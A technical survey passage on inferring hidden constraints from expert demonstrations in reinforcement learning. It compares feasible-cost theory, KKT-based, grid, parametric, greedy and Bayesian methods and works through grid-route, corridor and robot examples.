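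The feasible cost set can therefore exclude the true cost function. If D really is off limits, the true cost function gives D a positive cost and so fails the third condition, even though the expert's policy is optimal under it. Preferring small constraints is an extra assumption. It may be reasonable, but no number of demonstrations of B would test it.

Yue and colleagues ran their algorithms on four grids where actions had a 5% chance of being random, and the effect appeared in two of them. In those two, the overlap between the learned and the true constraints leveled off below a perfect score. They explain that the missing constraints did not affect what was optimal for the expert. The learned policies still eventually matched the expert's reward and cost, so those two measures would not have revealed the omission.

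*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the theory but drops the word "minimal" from the definition, so a cost function is feasible if and only if the expert's policy is optimal under it. The paper keeps the lemma with its three conditions, which no longer match the definition. A cost function that forbids both A and D makes B optimal, so it is feasible under the new definition, but it fails the lemma's third condition. Making the two agree requires either restoring the old definition or dropping that condition.

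Ties in reward cause a similar problem. The informal explanation in the 2024 paper implies that C is forbidden, and the lemma assigns C zero cost, but the expert's optimality doesn't determine whether C is allowed.

There is another problem with soft constraints. The proof considers one departure from the expert's policy at a time, but two departures together can pay for each other. Suppose a driver makes two trips a day with a total budget of 1 and no discounting:

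| Trip | Expert's choice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Fast road: reward 3, cost 1 | Slow road: reward 2, cost 0 |
| Evening | Slow road: reward 2, cost 0 | Fast road: reward 7, cost 1 |

The expert earns 5 and spends the whole budget. Taking the slow road in the morning would lower both reward and cost, so it counts as non-critical. Taking the fast road in the evening would raise both, so it counts as constraint-violating. A driver who made both changes would earn 9 at the same total cost of 1, so the expert is not optimal, even though all three conditions hold and the lemma implies that these costs explain the expert's behavior. Under soft constraints, the conditions can therefore admit costs that do not explain the behavior.

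### The expert's policy off the demonstrated path

The feasible cost set classifies each state-action pair separately, so it seems to avoid the question of which step is at fault. It can do this because the reward advantage is calculated as if the expert takes over right after the departure. If the expert would behave optimally from there, every later step is permitted, so the departure itself must be the violation.

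But this requires knowing what the expert would do in places the expert never goes. Suppose there is no discounting and route A now has two steps, one onto the lawn and one from the lawn to the goal. Each step has a reward of −1, as does stepping back off the lawn. The demonstrations still show only B.

If an expert standing on the lawn would walk on to the goal, stepping onto the lawn leads to a total of −2. That is an advantage of +2 over B, so stepping onto the lawn is forbidden under the theory. If the expert would instead turn back and take B, stepping onto the lawn leads to −6, an advantage of −2, so it is permitted. Walking on from the lawn to the goal would then have an advantage of +4, so that step is forbidden instead. Recordings of B therefore fit both "keep off the lawn" and "do not cross the lawn".

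Yue, Wang and colleagues assume that the learner can query any state-action pair and receive a resulting state and the action the expert would take in the queried state. In the 2024 paper, the learner explores the environment itself and observes the expert's choice in each state it visits. Both settings give the learner much more information than a set of demonstrations. The learner would have to stand in the middle of the lawn and ask the expert what to do next, because even unlimited recordings of B would not show this.

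A learner with only recordings of the expert can still use departures that immediately rejoin the demonstrated path, because it has seen what the expert does from that point on. This is why single-point changes are so informative in the method of Chou and colleagues.

### What stays undetermined

Even if the expert is perfectly optimal and the reward is exactly right, demonstrations of one task leave several things open:

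- Unprofitable behavior may be forbidden or permitted. An optimal expert avoids detour D in either case.
- Behavior that ties with the expert's may be forbidden or permitted. The expert can take B every day even if C is open.
- Some places are unreachable from the start, or reachable only by breaking another rule. If a flower bed is surrounded by forbidden lawn, no demonstration can show whether the flower bed is forbidden as well. This makes no difference to the current task, but it would matter to a robot that started next to the flowers.
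- When every better route crosses several unvisited cells, the forbidden one may be any of them, or there may be more than one.
- The scale of the costs is arbitrary. Under a hard constraint, forbidden pairs can have any positive costs. Under a soft one, multiplying all the costs and the budget by ten permits exactly the same policies.

Of these, only the scale is always harmless. The others can hide a difference in what the rule allows, and that difference may matter in a new task.

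### When the expert is not optimal

Inferring that a better path is forbidden because the expert never takes it fails if the expert could have done better within the rules. Suppose the lawn is open to everyone, but the expert has never noticed the shortcut, A, and always takes B. Any hard constraint that makes B optimal must forbid A, so a learner that assumes the expert is optimal will forbid it. The maximum-entropy model allows for occasional mistakes but not for the same mistake every time, so ten demonstrations of B would still favor the false prohibition by millions to one.

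In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that if the demonstrations were suboptimal, their method would learn alternative constraints under which those demonstrations become optimal.

One remedy is to require a larger gain before concluding that a route is forbidden. Chou and colleagues suppose that the expert's effort is at most $1+\delta$ times the least effort that the rules allow. A route must then be forbidden if it takes less than the expert's effort divided by $1+\delta$. The expert's route, B, takes an effort of 4. With $\delta=0.5$, the threshold is about 2.7, so A, which takes an effort of 2, is still provably forbidden. With $\delta=1$, the threshold is exactly 2, and the learner can no longer tell whether A is forbidden.

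*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) makes a similar assumption in terms of reward, that each demonstration earns at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best permitted reward. We can therefore infer that a trajectory is forbidden only if it earns more than the demonstration's reward divided by $1-\delta$. This version makes sense only if total rewards are positive.

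The margin $\delta$ has to come from outside the demonstrations, because the demonstrations in the example are identical whether A is forbidden or permitted. The expert is perfect if A is forbidden, but puts in twice the necessary effort if A is permitted.

Chou and colleagues tried a graded version with people steering a simulated car around an obstacle and between trees. They treated any trajectory that took less than 90% of the driver's effort as certainly forbidden. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that a trajectory was forbidden fell steadily from one to zero, reaching one half at 95%. The learned constraint had the largest error of all their experiments. They expected this because some trajectories could be mislabeled.

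Another remedy is to assume less about the expert. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, argue that it can be unreasonable to require nearly globally optimal demonstrations from people. They require only local optimality, meaning that no small permitted change would improve the demonstration. This suits someone who drives a familiar route smoothly without having compared it with every other route. But a better route far from the expert's is then no evidence of a constraint, because the expert may never have considered it. If the lawn is on the other side of the park from B, the learner will not wrongly infer that an open lawn is closed, but it also can no longer detect a real closure.

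## Assuming a form for the constraint

When every better route crosses several cells the expert never visited, the expert's choices don't show which of those cells is forbidden. Knowing something about the form of the constraint can settle this. Suppose the lawn on route A is three cells wide, and the learner knows that the park's rules apply to whole surfaces. The expert passed up a better route across the lawn, so at least one lawn cell must be forbidden, which means all the grass must be. If B and C are both paved, C must be permitted, even though the expert never took it. If D is gravel, the learner still can't tell whether it is permitted.

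Of the 32 possible constraints, 28 explain the demonstrations. The assumption leaves only two of these, one that forbids grass and one that forbids both grass and gravel.

### Cells on which every explanation agrees

The grid method that Chou and colleagues published in 2018 makes this kind of reasoning systematic:

1. Divide the space into cells, and give each cell $z$ a variable $O(z)$ that is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted.
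2. Require $\sum O(z)=0$ over the cells of each demonstration, because the expert obeyed the rule.
3. Sample trajectories that take less effort than a demonstration, and require $\sum O(z)\ge 1$ over the cells of each one, because a better but unused trajectory must break the rule somewhere.
4. Solve an integer program (a problem whose variables are whole numbers) to find an assignment that meets all these conditions.

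The sampling method, hit-and-run, starts from a qualifying trajectory, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it in the qualifying set, and repeats.

Many assignments usually remain. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all constraints $\theta$ that have the assumed form and fit the data, and let $A(\theta)$ be the region that $\theta$ forbids. The *guaranteed-unsafe* set contains the places that every constraint in $\mathcal F$ forbids, and the *guaranteed-safe* set contains the places that every one permits:

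$$G_{\text{unsafe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal F}A(\theta),\qquad G_{\text{safe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal F}A(\theta)^c .$$

Anything in neither set remains undecided. If the true constraint is in $\mathcal F$, both sets are correct, because it is one of the constraints that agree.

To test a cell, the learner sets its variable to 0 and runs the solver again. If no solution exists, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. For the three-cell lawn, the variables only have to add up to at least 1, so any one of them could be 0 and none of the cells is guaranteed unsafe. If another demonstration crosses the first two cells, the third becomes guaranteed unsafe.

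The grid method assumes almost nothing about the shape of the constraint, so it can't show that an unvisited cell is permitted. Forbidding every unvisited cell satisfies all the conditions, so this constraint is always in $\mathcal F$, and only the cells the expert visited are guaranteed safe.

### What the grid method can learn

Chou and colleagues show that in continuous time, the one-step strip where the learner can be certain of prohibitions shrinks to the edge of the forbidden region. What can be learned also depends on the expert's objective. If the expert is minimizing path length, the learner can infer no prohibitions from a straight stretch of a demonstration, because no shorter path exists. Restrictive dynamics also limit learning, because the system may have only one way to get from one point to another.

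Every cell found to be guaranteed unsafe is provably forbidden if two conditions hold. Each cell must be entirely permitted or entirely forbidden, and each sampled trajectory must have a recorded point in every cell it crosses. If the recording skips a cell, the learner may miss the real violation and mark a permitted cell as forbidden. The error is then at most the distance the system could travel during the sampled stretch, which can be large. In an experiment with a simulated car that could turn only gradually, the method wrongly marked a cluster of permitted cells as forbidden.

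In a simpler experiment, the forbidden region was U-shaped and the agent could move in any direction. The guaranteed-unsafe set was much smaller than the true region. It missed cells along the long straight edges because no shorter path entered only one of them. When the researchers added a preference for neighboring cells to have the same status, the program recovered the whole region without error. But this preference only selects one of the constraints consistent with the demonstrations, so the result isn't guaranteed to be correct.

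A good choice of form can help a lot. In another experiment, a robot crossed hilly terrain, where it would slip if the slope reached 0.05. The learner started with the information that the constraint depended only on slope, so it divided slopes into steps of 0.005 instead of dividing up the map. It recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration.

### From cells to shapes

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, replace the grid with shapes described by a few numbers. Assuming a shape lets the learner draw firm conclusions about places the expert never visited. Suppose the forbidden region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and the learner knows that the points (2, 3) and (5, 4) are forbidden. Every point with a first coordinate from 2 to 5 and a second from 3 to 4 must also be forbidden. If the expert passed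 through (6, 3.5), the point (7, 3.5) must be permitted, because any such rectangle containing it and the two forbidden points would also contain (6, 3.5).

Assuming a shape also makes problems with many dimensions manageable. In one experiment, a robot arm with seven joints had to keep its hand within limits on position and orientation. These limits form a six-dimensional box, which takes 12 numbers to describe. A grid with only ten cells along each dimension would have a million cells.

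With seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations, all of the method's guarantees were correct, and the guaranteed sets nearly matched the true ones. With five demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality, the method forbade slightly too much. In another test, it recovered a quadrotor's angular velocity limits exactly from two demonstrations.

The paper also reports results for a neural network trained on the same sampled trajectories. On the arm, the network was less accurate, and its accuracy sometimes fell when the researchers added demonstrations. They explain that the network learns one constraint that roughly fits the data, while their method uses every constraint that fits exactly.

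Most of these demonstrations were chosen to be informative about the constraint. When Chou and colleagues repeated a U-shape experiment with 35 random pairs of start and goal instead of six selected demonstrations, the method was about as accurate. It learned more of the permitted region but less of the forbidden one, because many of the random demonstrations did not come near the constraint.

### What touching a limit reveals

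Sampling better trajectories becomes difficult when the dynamics are complicated. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* avoids sampling by using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any locally optimal solution must satisfy under mild regularity assumptions. Write the constraint as $c(x)\le 0$ and leave out the terms for the dynamics and the known constraints. The conditions are then

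$$\nabla r(x)=\lambda\,\nabla c(x),\qquad c(x)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,c(x)=0 .$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ measures how quickly the reward would rise if the limit were relaxed slightly. The first condition, *stationarity*, requires the reward's gradient to balance the constraint's gradient multiplied by $\lambda$. The second requires the expert to obey the constraint, and the third requires $\lambda$ not to be negative. The last, *complementary slackness*, allows $\lambda$ to be positive only when the expert is exactly at the limit.

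Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a wall at an unknown position $w$, so that $c(x)=x-w$. The robot starts at 0, and its reward is minus the squared distance between its stopping point and a marker.

| Marker | Robot stops at | Slope of the reward there | Multiplier | Position of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 m | 8 | 8 | Exactly 6 m |
| 3 m | 3 m | 0 | 0 | 3 m or farther |

When the marker is at 10 m, the robot stops at 6 m even though moving forward would still increase the reward, so something must be blocking it. The multiplier is 8, and complementary slackness gives $8(6-w)=0$, so the wall is at 6 m. When the marker is at 3 m, going farther wouldn't increase the reward, so the multiplier is zero. Complementary slackness then holds for any $w$. This demonstration shows only that the wall isn't before 3 m, and repeating it wouldn't narrow down the location any further.

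A positive slope reveals the unknown wall only if no known limit explains the slope. Suppose the nominal model includes a cable that keeps the robot from going past 6 m. The cable alone could then account for the whole multiplier of 8, and the wall might be anywhere at 6 m or beyond.

For real trajectories, the learner treats the constraint's parameters and all the multipliers as unknowns and searches for values that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration at once. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations* formulates this search as a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous and whole-number variables. As in the grid method, the learner tests a point by assuming it is permitted and checking whether any solution remains.

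The paper proves that a learner who assumes the demonstrations are locally optimal can never establish more prohibitions than one who assumes they are globally optimal and considers every better trajectory, and may establish far fewer. In one example, two demonstrations bend around a box-shaped obstacle. If they are globally optimal, shorter paths through the box show that part of it is forbidden. If they are only locally optimal, an infinitely thin horizontal barrier touching both bends would explain them as well as the box does, so the learner can't identify any area as guaranteed safe or unsafe.

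In practice, the sampling method samples only a fraction of the better trajectories, and the KKT method can learn more. The paper tests both on a robot bartender with 15 unknown constraint parameters, including the edges of the bar and the space to leave around a customer. From five human demonstrations, the KKT method fully recovered the permitted and forbidden regions in about 17 seconds of computation. The sampling method did not identify the bar top and the cabinet as forbidden. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the KKT method's result, because the human demonstrations were not exactly optimal and the researchers had to minimize violations of the KKT conditions instead of requiring them to hold.

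### Flat boundaries

*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) considers affine constraints, whose boundaries are flat. Two distinct points determine a line, and three points that aren't in a line determine a plane. Similarly, if the learner knows which demonstrated states lie on each boundary, and each boundary has enough independent ones, it can recover every boundary exactly by solving linear equations.

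Learners rarely know this, so the paper combines the violations of stationarity and complementary slackness into a single error and tries to minimize it. The algorithm alternates between solving for the multipliers with the boundary fixed and solving for the boundary with the multipliers fixed. Each step is a least-squares problem, which is much easier to solve than a mixed-integer program. The algorithm converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution, so the paper suggests running it several times. Because the number of constraints is also unknown, the learner adds boundaries one at a time until the error stops falling much.

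With ten demonstrations in a two-dimensional task with two constraints, Papadimitriou and Li's method recovered most of the permitted region. The earlier KKT method found only rectangles around the demonstrations, with a similar rate of wrongly permitted area. Papadimitriou and Li describe their constraints as less conservative. But the two methods had different goals, since the earlier one included only places it could guarantee were safe, while the new one gave its single best estimate. The earlier method also searched for safe rectangles around only ten query points. The researchers chose starting positions that would make the demonstrations interact with the constraints, and they note that inference can be inaccurate without such interaction.

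### Learned dynamics and synthetic violations

These KKT methods need equations for the dynamics. Counterfactual KKT, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead trains a neural network on the expert's transitions to predict the next state. If the form of the constraint is known, a mixed-integer program can then estimate its parameters using the learned dynamics.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with one unknown number per task and one expert trajectory. They recovered the squared radius of an obstacle exactly for a quadcopter (64) and approximately for a simulated swimmer (0.048 instead of 0.040). Two other robots had to stay in front of a set position, and the true limit was −3. The estimate was −2.98 for a running robot but −2.05 for a four-legged one. The second estimate wrongly forbids almost a full unit of permitted space. The researchers link this larger error to the four-legged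 robot's demonstrations, which fit the KKT conditions less well.

If the form is unknown, a second neural network represents the constraint as a function $\hat c$, with positive values for forbidden state-action pairs. Its training loss has five parts:

- **Stationarity:** a penalty when the reward's pull at an expert transition is not balanced by the constraint and the learned dynamics.
- **Feasibility:** a penalty when $\hat c$ is positive at an expert transition.
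- **Complementary slackness:** a penalty on the square of $\lambda\hat c$.
- **Activity:** a penalty on $|\hat c|$, which keeps the network from placing every expert transition far inside the permitted region.
- **Counterfactuals:** a penalty when the average of $\hat c$ along a synthetic trajectory that beats the expert's is below a positive margin.

The KKT part is only loosely based on the exact conditions. The full conditions link all the steps of a trajectory, but training with them caused numerical errors for two robots and ruined the rewards of the others, so the method treats each transition separately. It also computes the multiplier from $\hat c$ instead of solving for it. With the settings in the paper, the multiplier is 50 at the boundary and still about 27 where $\hat c=-1$. It therefore can't be used to tell whether the robot is at the boundary, unlike in the corridor example,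 where a zero multiplier meant that the robot wasn't touching the wall.

The activity penalty could also make the learned constraint too strict, because it pulls every expert transition toward the boundary, even those far from any limit. Zhang and colleagues tested this penalty in a simplified version of the method without the stationarity and slackness terms. For all five robots, removing the penalty increased the share of ordinary transitions that the network accepted. For a hopping robot, the share rose from 9% to 45%, almost exactly the share that the true constraint allowed.

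The synthetic trajectories supply most of the information about what is forbidden. Without them, the network accepted more transitions than the true constraint did for four of the five robots, and for those four it distinguished permitted from forbidden states little or no better than chance.

The researchers mainly compared Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, which also learns constraints from fixed datasets but needs extra trajectories that may break the rule. In four simulated mazes, they divided the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area the two covered. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. Every method had to mark as forbidden the 15% of positions it scored as most dangerous, so the results measure how well each method located the forbidden region but not whether it would have forbidden too much. A planner using the learned constraints spent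 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas with Counterfactual KKT and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE.

For the five simulated robots, the table shows the average number of steps that broke the rule in a test of 1,000 steps.

| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged, joint-speed limit | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopping, foot-angle limit | 110.6 | 17.6 |
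| Running, position limit | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walking, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Average reward rose in the joint-speed and foot-angle tasks and fell in the other three. The constraint network learned from 50,000 expert transitions and no unsafe data. However, the researchers then trained the final policies on a dataset that also included 200,000 suboptimal transitions, after removing those the network rejected. The results therefore don't show that a robot could learn the whole task from safe data alone.

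The synthetic trajectories also require the expert to be globally optimal, which is a stronger assumption than the KKT conditions need. If the expert has overlooked a permitted shortcut, the method may generate that shortcut and train the network to forbid it.

The dynamics model may also be unreliable away from the demonstrations. For the robots, the method adds so much noise to the expert's actions that more than 60% of the resulting values hit the robot's limits. The model was trained only on expert transitions, which may include few like these. Even so, for every robot, at least 92% of the selected trajectories contained a real violation. That is good evidence for these five tasks, but on a new task nobody would have the true constraint to check against.

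### When the true constraint has another form

If no constraint of the assumed form fits the data, the program has no solution, which shows that an assumption is wrong. A wrong form that still fits is more dangerous. Suppose the corridor has no wall, but the stretch from 6 m to 7 m is off limits and the robot can't jump over it. An expert heading for a marker at 10 m still stops at 6 m. A learner that assumes a wall will classify everything beyond 6 m as guaranteed unsafe, although 8 m is permitted. A wrong form can also make a forbidden place look safe. In the park, a learner that assumes the rules depend only on the surface will classify C as guaranteed safe, even if C is closed for repairs.

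Both guarantees depend on the true constraint being in the assumed family $\mathcal F$, so both fail if it isn't. The remaining constraints may then all agree with one another and still all be wrong.

Chou and colleagues studied this problem for regions made of several boxes when the learner doesn't know how many. Their method starts with one box and adds another whenever the current number can't fit the data. In the first version of the U-shape experiment, the true region needed three boxes, but two were enough to fit the first two demonstrations. The method then wrongly marked some permitted space as guaranteed unsafe. Two boxes could not fit the third demonstration, so the method added another, which removed the error but reduced the area it could classify with certainty.

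They prove that with this procedure every learned box overlaps the true forbidden region, so a box may extend too far but can't lie entirely outside that region. However, data alone can't show that the learner has enough boxes, because part of the constraint may lie where no demonstration has tested it.

If an upper limit on the number of boxes is known, the learner can avoid false guarantees by allowing that many from the start. The guarantees stay correct even if the limit is much too high, but the guaranteed sets may be small, because each extra box adds more ways to explain the same demonstrations.

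## Penalties and priors that favor small constraints

Even when the form of a constraint is unknown, a learner can start from the assumption that most behavior is permitted and add a prohibition only if it explains enough of what the expert did. In the four-route example, the learner should forbid A, because the evidence supports that prohibition by millions to one, and permit D, because there is almost no evidence against it. Whether it forbids C depends on how strongly the penalty or prior favors small constraints.

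### A price for each prohibition

The most direct method charges a price $\lambda$ for every forbidden cell:

$$\max_C\ \frac1N\log P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)-\lambda\,|C| ,$$

where $|C|$ is the number of forbidden cells. Forbidding A, then C, then D raises the log-likelihood per demonstration by 1.539, 0.684 and 0.018. A price below 0.018 therefore leaves all three cells forbidden. A price between 0.018 and 0.684 forbids A and C, a price between 0.684 and 1.539 forbids only A, and a higher price forbids nothing.

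Scobee and Sastry consider a penalty of this kind, on the number of *minimal constraints*, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. The penalty would discourage overfitting, but the learner would have to compare every combination of candidates, and each extra candidate doubles the number of combinations. Their test grid has 81 cells, eight moves and three features, which gives 92 candidates and about $5\times10^{27}$ combinations. They also mention choosing from a short library of plausible constraints, which requires domain knowledge. Their own algorithm avoids comparing every combination by adding one minimal constraint at a time.

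### The greedy algorithm

Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate how a maximum-entropy agent would behave under the prohibitions chosen so far.
2. For each candidate, find the share of that agent's trajectories that would break it at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that any demonstration breaks, and pick the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Add it if it improves the fit by more than a set threshold. Otherwise stop.

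Step 2 uses the share of trajectories that visit a cell at least once, whereas standard methods calculate the average number of visits. If 10% of trajectories cross a cell five times each, the average is 0.5, but forbidding the cell removes only 10% of the probability. Scobee and Sastry modified the standard calculation to count each trajectory once. The shares also put states, actions and features on one scale, so the algorithm can compare "keep off this cell" with "never move diagonally".

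Step 3 is unforgiving. If one demonstrator clips the corner of a forbidden cell, the algorithm can never learn that the cell is forbidden.

For step 4, Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the observed distribution of trajectories $P_D$ and the predicted one:

$$D_{KL}=\sum_\tau P_D(\tau)\log\frac{P_D(\tau)}{P(\tau\mid C)} .$$

They chose the divergence because, unlike the probability of the whole dataset, it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Only the denominator depends on $C$, so a new prohibition lowers the divergence by as much as it raises the log-likelihood per demonstration. That amount is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of predicted trajectories the prohibition would remove, from step 2. With their threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore accepts a candidate only if it would remove more than $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%,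 of the predicted trajectories. On the four routes, it accepts A and C and rejects D.

If C is open and the expert takes B out of habit, forbidding C is still a mistake. The threshold would have to exceed 0.684 to avoid it, and the algorithm would then ignore any prohibition that removed less than half of the predicted behavior.

The link between the threshold and $p$ also shows how many demonstrations the algorithm needs. Suppose a candidate is permitted and its share is 9.5%. If the expert is as random as the model assumes, the chance that no demonstration includes the candidate is $e^{-0.1N}$, which is 37% with ten demonstrations and about 1 in 22,000 with 100. If the threshold is lowered to 0.01, a permitted candidate at the new threshold has a 37% chance of being absent from all 100 demonstrations.

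Scobee and Sastry prove a bound on how much the algorithm loses by choosing one candidate at a time. After $i$ rounds, the probability it has removed is at least

$$1-\Big(\frac{i-1}{i}\Big)^i$$

times the most that any $i$ candidates could remove. The factor is 75% for two rounds and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. Choosing the set that covers the most probability is a known hard problem, *maximum coverage*, and the bound carries over from it.

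The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the likelihood depends on how much probability remains. If the best three candidates would remove 99% of the probability, they would raise the log-likelihood by 4.6. The greedy choice is only guaranteed to remove about 70%, which would raise it by 1.2.

It also does not ensure that the chosen prohibitions are true. Suppose six equally good routes are all better than the expert's. Forbidding cell Y blocks routes 1 to 3, forbidding cell Z blocks routes 4 to 6, and forbidding cell X blocks routes 2 to 5. Forbidding Y and Z would block all six. The algorithm starts with X because it blocks the most routes, and then has to add both Y and Z to block routes 1 and 6. It never removes X, even though X may be permitted.

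### Tests on a grid and on people

In the main simulated test, Scobee and Sastry used 100 demonstrations on the nine-by-nine grid. The reward favored short paths, and the true constraints included a feature, actions and states. The algorithm chose a forbidden feature first, then an action, then states, all of them true constraints. It missed the ban on moving up and to the left because, once the other prohibitions were in place, fewer than about 9.5% of the predicted trajectories would have included that move, so the stopping rule ended the search before adding it.

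They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random draws for each setting. False prohibitions became rarer with more demonstrations and with higher thresholds. They chose a threshold of 0.1 because it gave few false prohibitions while still fitting the demonstrations well. They could count false prohibitions only because they had set the true constraints themselves, so someone with a new environment couldn't tune the threshold this way.

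The researchers used the same threshold in a test where 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle in the middle of a room. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and considered only forbidden states. The algorithm marked some but not all of the obstacle's cells as forbidden, along with three cells outside it.

Scobee and Sastry explain that the obstacle cells their method marked already made the others unlikely to be visited. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, but might also have added more false cells. No threshold was clearly right for this room, because the three false cells met the threshold used while some cells of a solid obstacle did not.

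### A penalty inside a neural network

When states and actions are continuous, the learner can't list the candidate constraints, so Anwar and colleagues train the network described earlier. With parameters $\theta$, it gives each state-action pair a value $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, near 0 if forbidden and near 1 if permitted. The value of a trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the values of its steps, so a long trajectory can have a low value even when every step has a value near 1. For example, 100 steps with a value of 0.99 each give a trajectory value of about 0.37.

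Training alternates between the policy and the network. The policy learns to earn the known reward while keeping the expected value of $1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ very small. It then generates $M$ trajectories $\hat\tau_j$, and the likelihood gradient raises values along the demonstrations and lowers them along these trajectories. To keep the network from forbidding too much, Anwar and colleagues add the term

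$$R(\theta)=-\delta\sum_{\tau}\big|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big| ,$$

which covers both demonstrations and learner trajectories and rewards values close to 1. The weight $\delta$ must be below 1. They set it to 0.5 for a grid and a two-legged running robot, and to 0.6 for a four-legged robot.

This penalty differs from a price per forbidden cell in a way that makes it much weaker. Suppose again that the network could set every value separately, and consider a pair that the expert never used. If the penalty is an average over the learner's trajectories, as the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues describes it, the combined gradient with respect to $\log\zeta(s,a)$ is

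$$-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M n_j(s,a)\,\big[1-\delta\,\zeta(\hat\tau_j)\big] ,$$

where $n_j(s,a)$ is the number of times trajectory $j$ uses the pair. Since $\delta$ is below 1 and no value exceeds 1, the bracket is always positive and the gradient is never positive. The penalty slows the drift toward forbidding the pair but can't reverse it.

For route C with $\delta=0.5$, the penalty cancels half of the push while the route's value is still 1, but only 5% by the time the value has fallen to 0.1. If the penalty is a plain sum, as in the formula of Anwar and colleagues, it is stronger in proportion to the number of trajectories and can outweigh the push. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the penalty term appears with a plus sign inside a maximization, which would reward prohibitions instead of discouraging them.

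Leaving out the entropy bonus may have done more to keep the constraints small in the experiments. The derivation calls for this bonus, which puts unprofitable detours such as D at risk of being forbidden, but Anwar and colleagues list its weight as zero in every task.

Their ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, don't settle the matter because no experiment removes the size penalty. The studies remove *importance sampling*, which reweights old trajectories so that the network can reuse them, and *early stopping*, which halts the network's updates when the old trajectories become too unrepresentative. Both were important. The paper's evidence that its constraints are not too strict comes from applying one of them to other robots.

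Liu and colleagues' benchmark compared learned constraints with the true ones on seven-by-seven grids with four layouts of forbidden cells. Most methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the recovered constraints differed significantly from the true ones and were larger in most settings. The researchers conclude that the size penalties had a "limited" impact. The calculation above offers one explanation, but the benchmark doesn't test it because the penalty's weight wasn't varied.

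### From penalties to priors

A preference for small constraints can also take the form of a belief about how common prohibitions are. Suppose the learner starts with the belief that each cell is forbidden with probability $q$, independently of the others. For a given set $C$ of other prohibitions, the odds that a cell $z$ is forbidden after $N$ demonstrations that avoid it are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\Big(\frac{1}{1-p}\Big)^N ,$$

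where $p$ is the share of predicted trajectories that would cross $z$ if it were permitted. If no predicted trajectory crosses the cell, then $p=0$ and the odds are exactly what they were before the learner saw any data.

The table gives the results for ten demonstrations of B, averaged over all the possible sets of other prohibitions.

| Prior probability for each cell | A forbidden | C forbidden | D forbidden |
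|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 54.5% |
| 10% | Over 99.99% | 99.1% | 11.7% |
| 1% | Over 99.99% | 90.4% | 1.2% |

The demonstrations overwhelm the prior for A, but the posterior for D is roughly the same as its prior. The 1.2% figure for D therefore comes almost entirely from the choice of prior and should not be read as a finding about D.

Finding the single most probable constraint under this prior is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ for each prohibition, or about 4.6 for $q=1\%$. This total penalty stays fixed as data accumulate, so the penalty per demonstration falls. Scobee and Sastry's threshold is instead fixed at 0.1 per demonstration, so the total penalty grows with the data. The threshold corresponds to a prior probability of about 27% per candidate with ten demonstrations and less than 1 in 20,000 with 100, so it doesn't represent a belief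 about the world.

Each approach has a weakness with large datasets. The fixed threshold never accepts a true prohibition that removes only 5% of predicted behavior, however many demonstrations there are, while a learner with a fixed prior will eventually detect it. But if the expert never takes detours, the learner with a 1% prior will favor forbidding D after about 250 demonstrations of B, even if D is open, whereas the fixed threshold rejects that constraint at any sample size.

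In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer a distribution over constraints, as in their earlier work. Their method can use partial trajectories and even unconnected state-action pairs, and it allows for suboptimal experts and random outcomes. They report that it infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and so produces safer policies. The distribution also helps with *active learning*, in which the learner chooses what to ask. With a 10% prior, the learner in the example would gain almost nothing by asking about A, but one question about D would settle what more demonstrations of B could not.

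*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) presents a method that learns constraints from ranked groups of demonstrations and allows violations to differ in severity. Papadimitriou and Brown report that it recovers constraints more accurately than existing methods. A ranking can provide direct evidence about bad behavior, which an obedient expert never demonstrates, but the user has to do the extra work of saying which groups are better.

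### Uncertainty in larger problems

For continuous problems, Liu and colleagues' benchmark paper introduces a variational method, which approximates the distribution over constraints with a simpler family that a network can learn. For each state-action pair, the network outputs the two parameters of a *Beta distribution*, a flexible distribution over numbers from 0 to 1. The distribution describes how permissible the pair may be. Training maximizes

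$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log P(\text{demonstrations}\mid\phi)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big) ,$$

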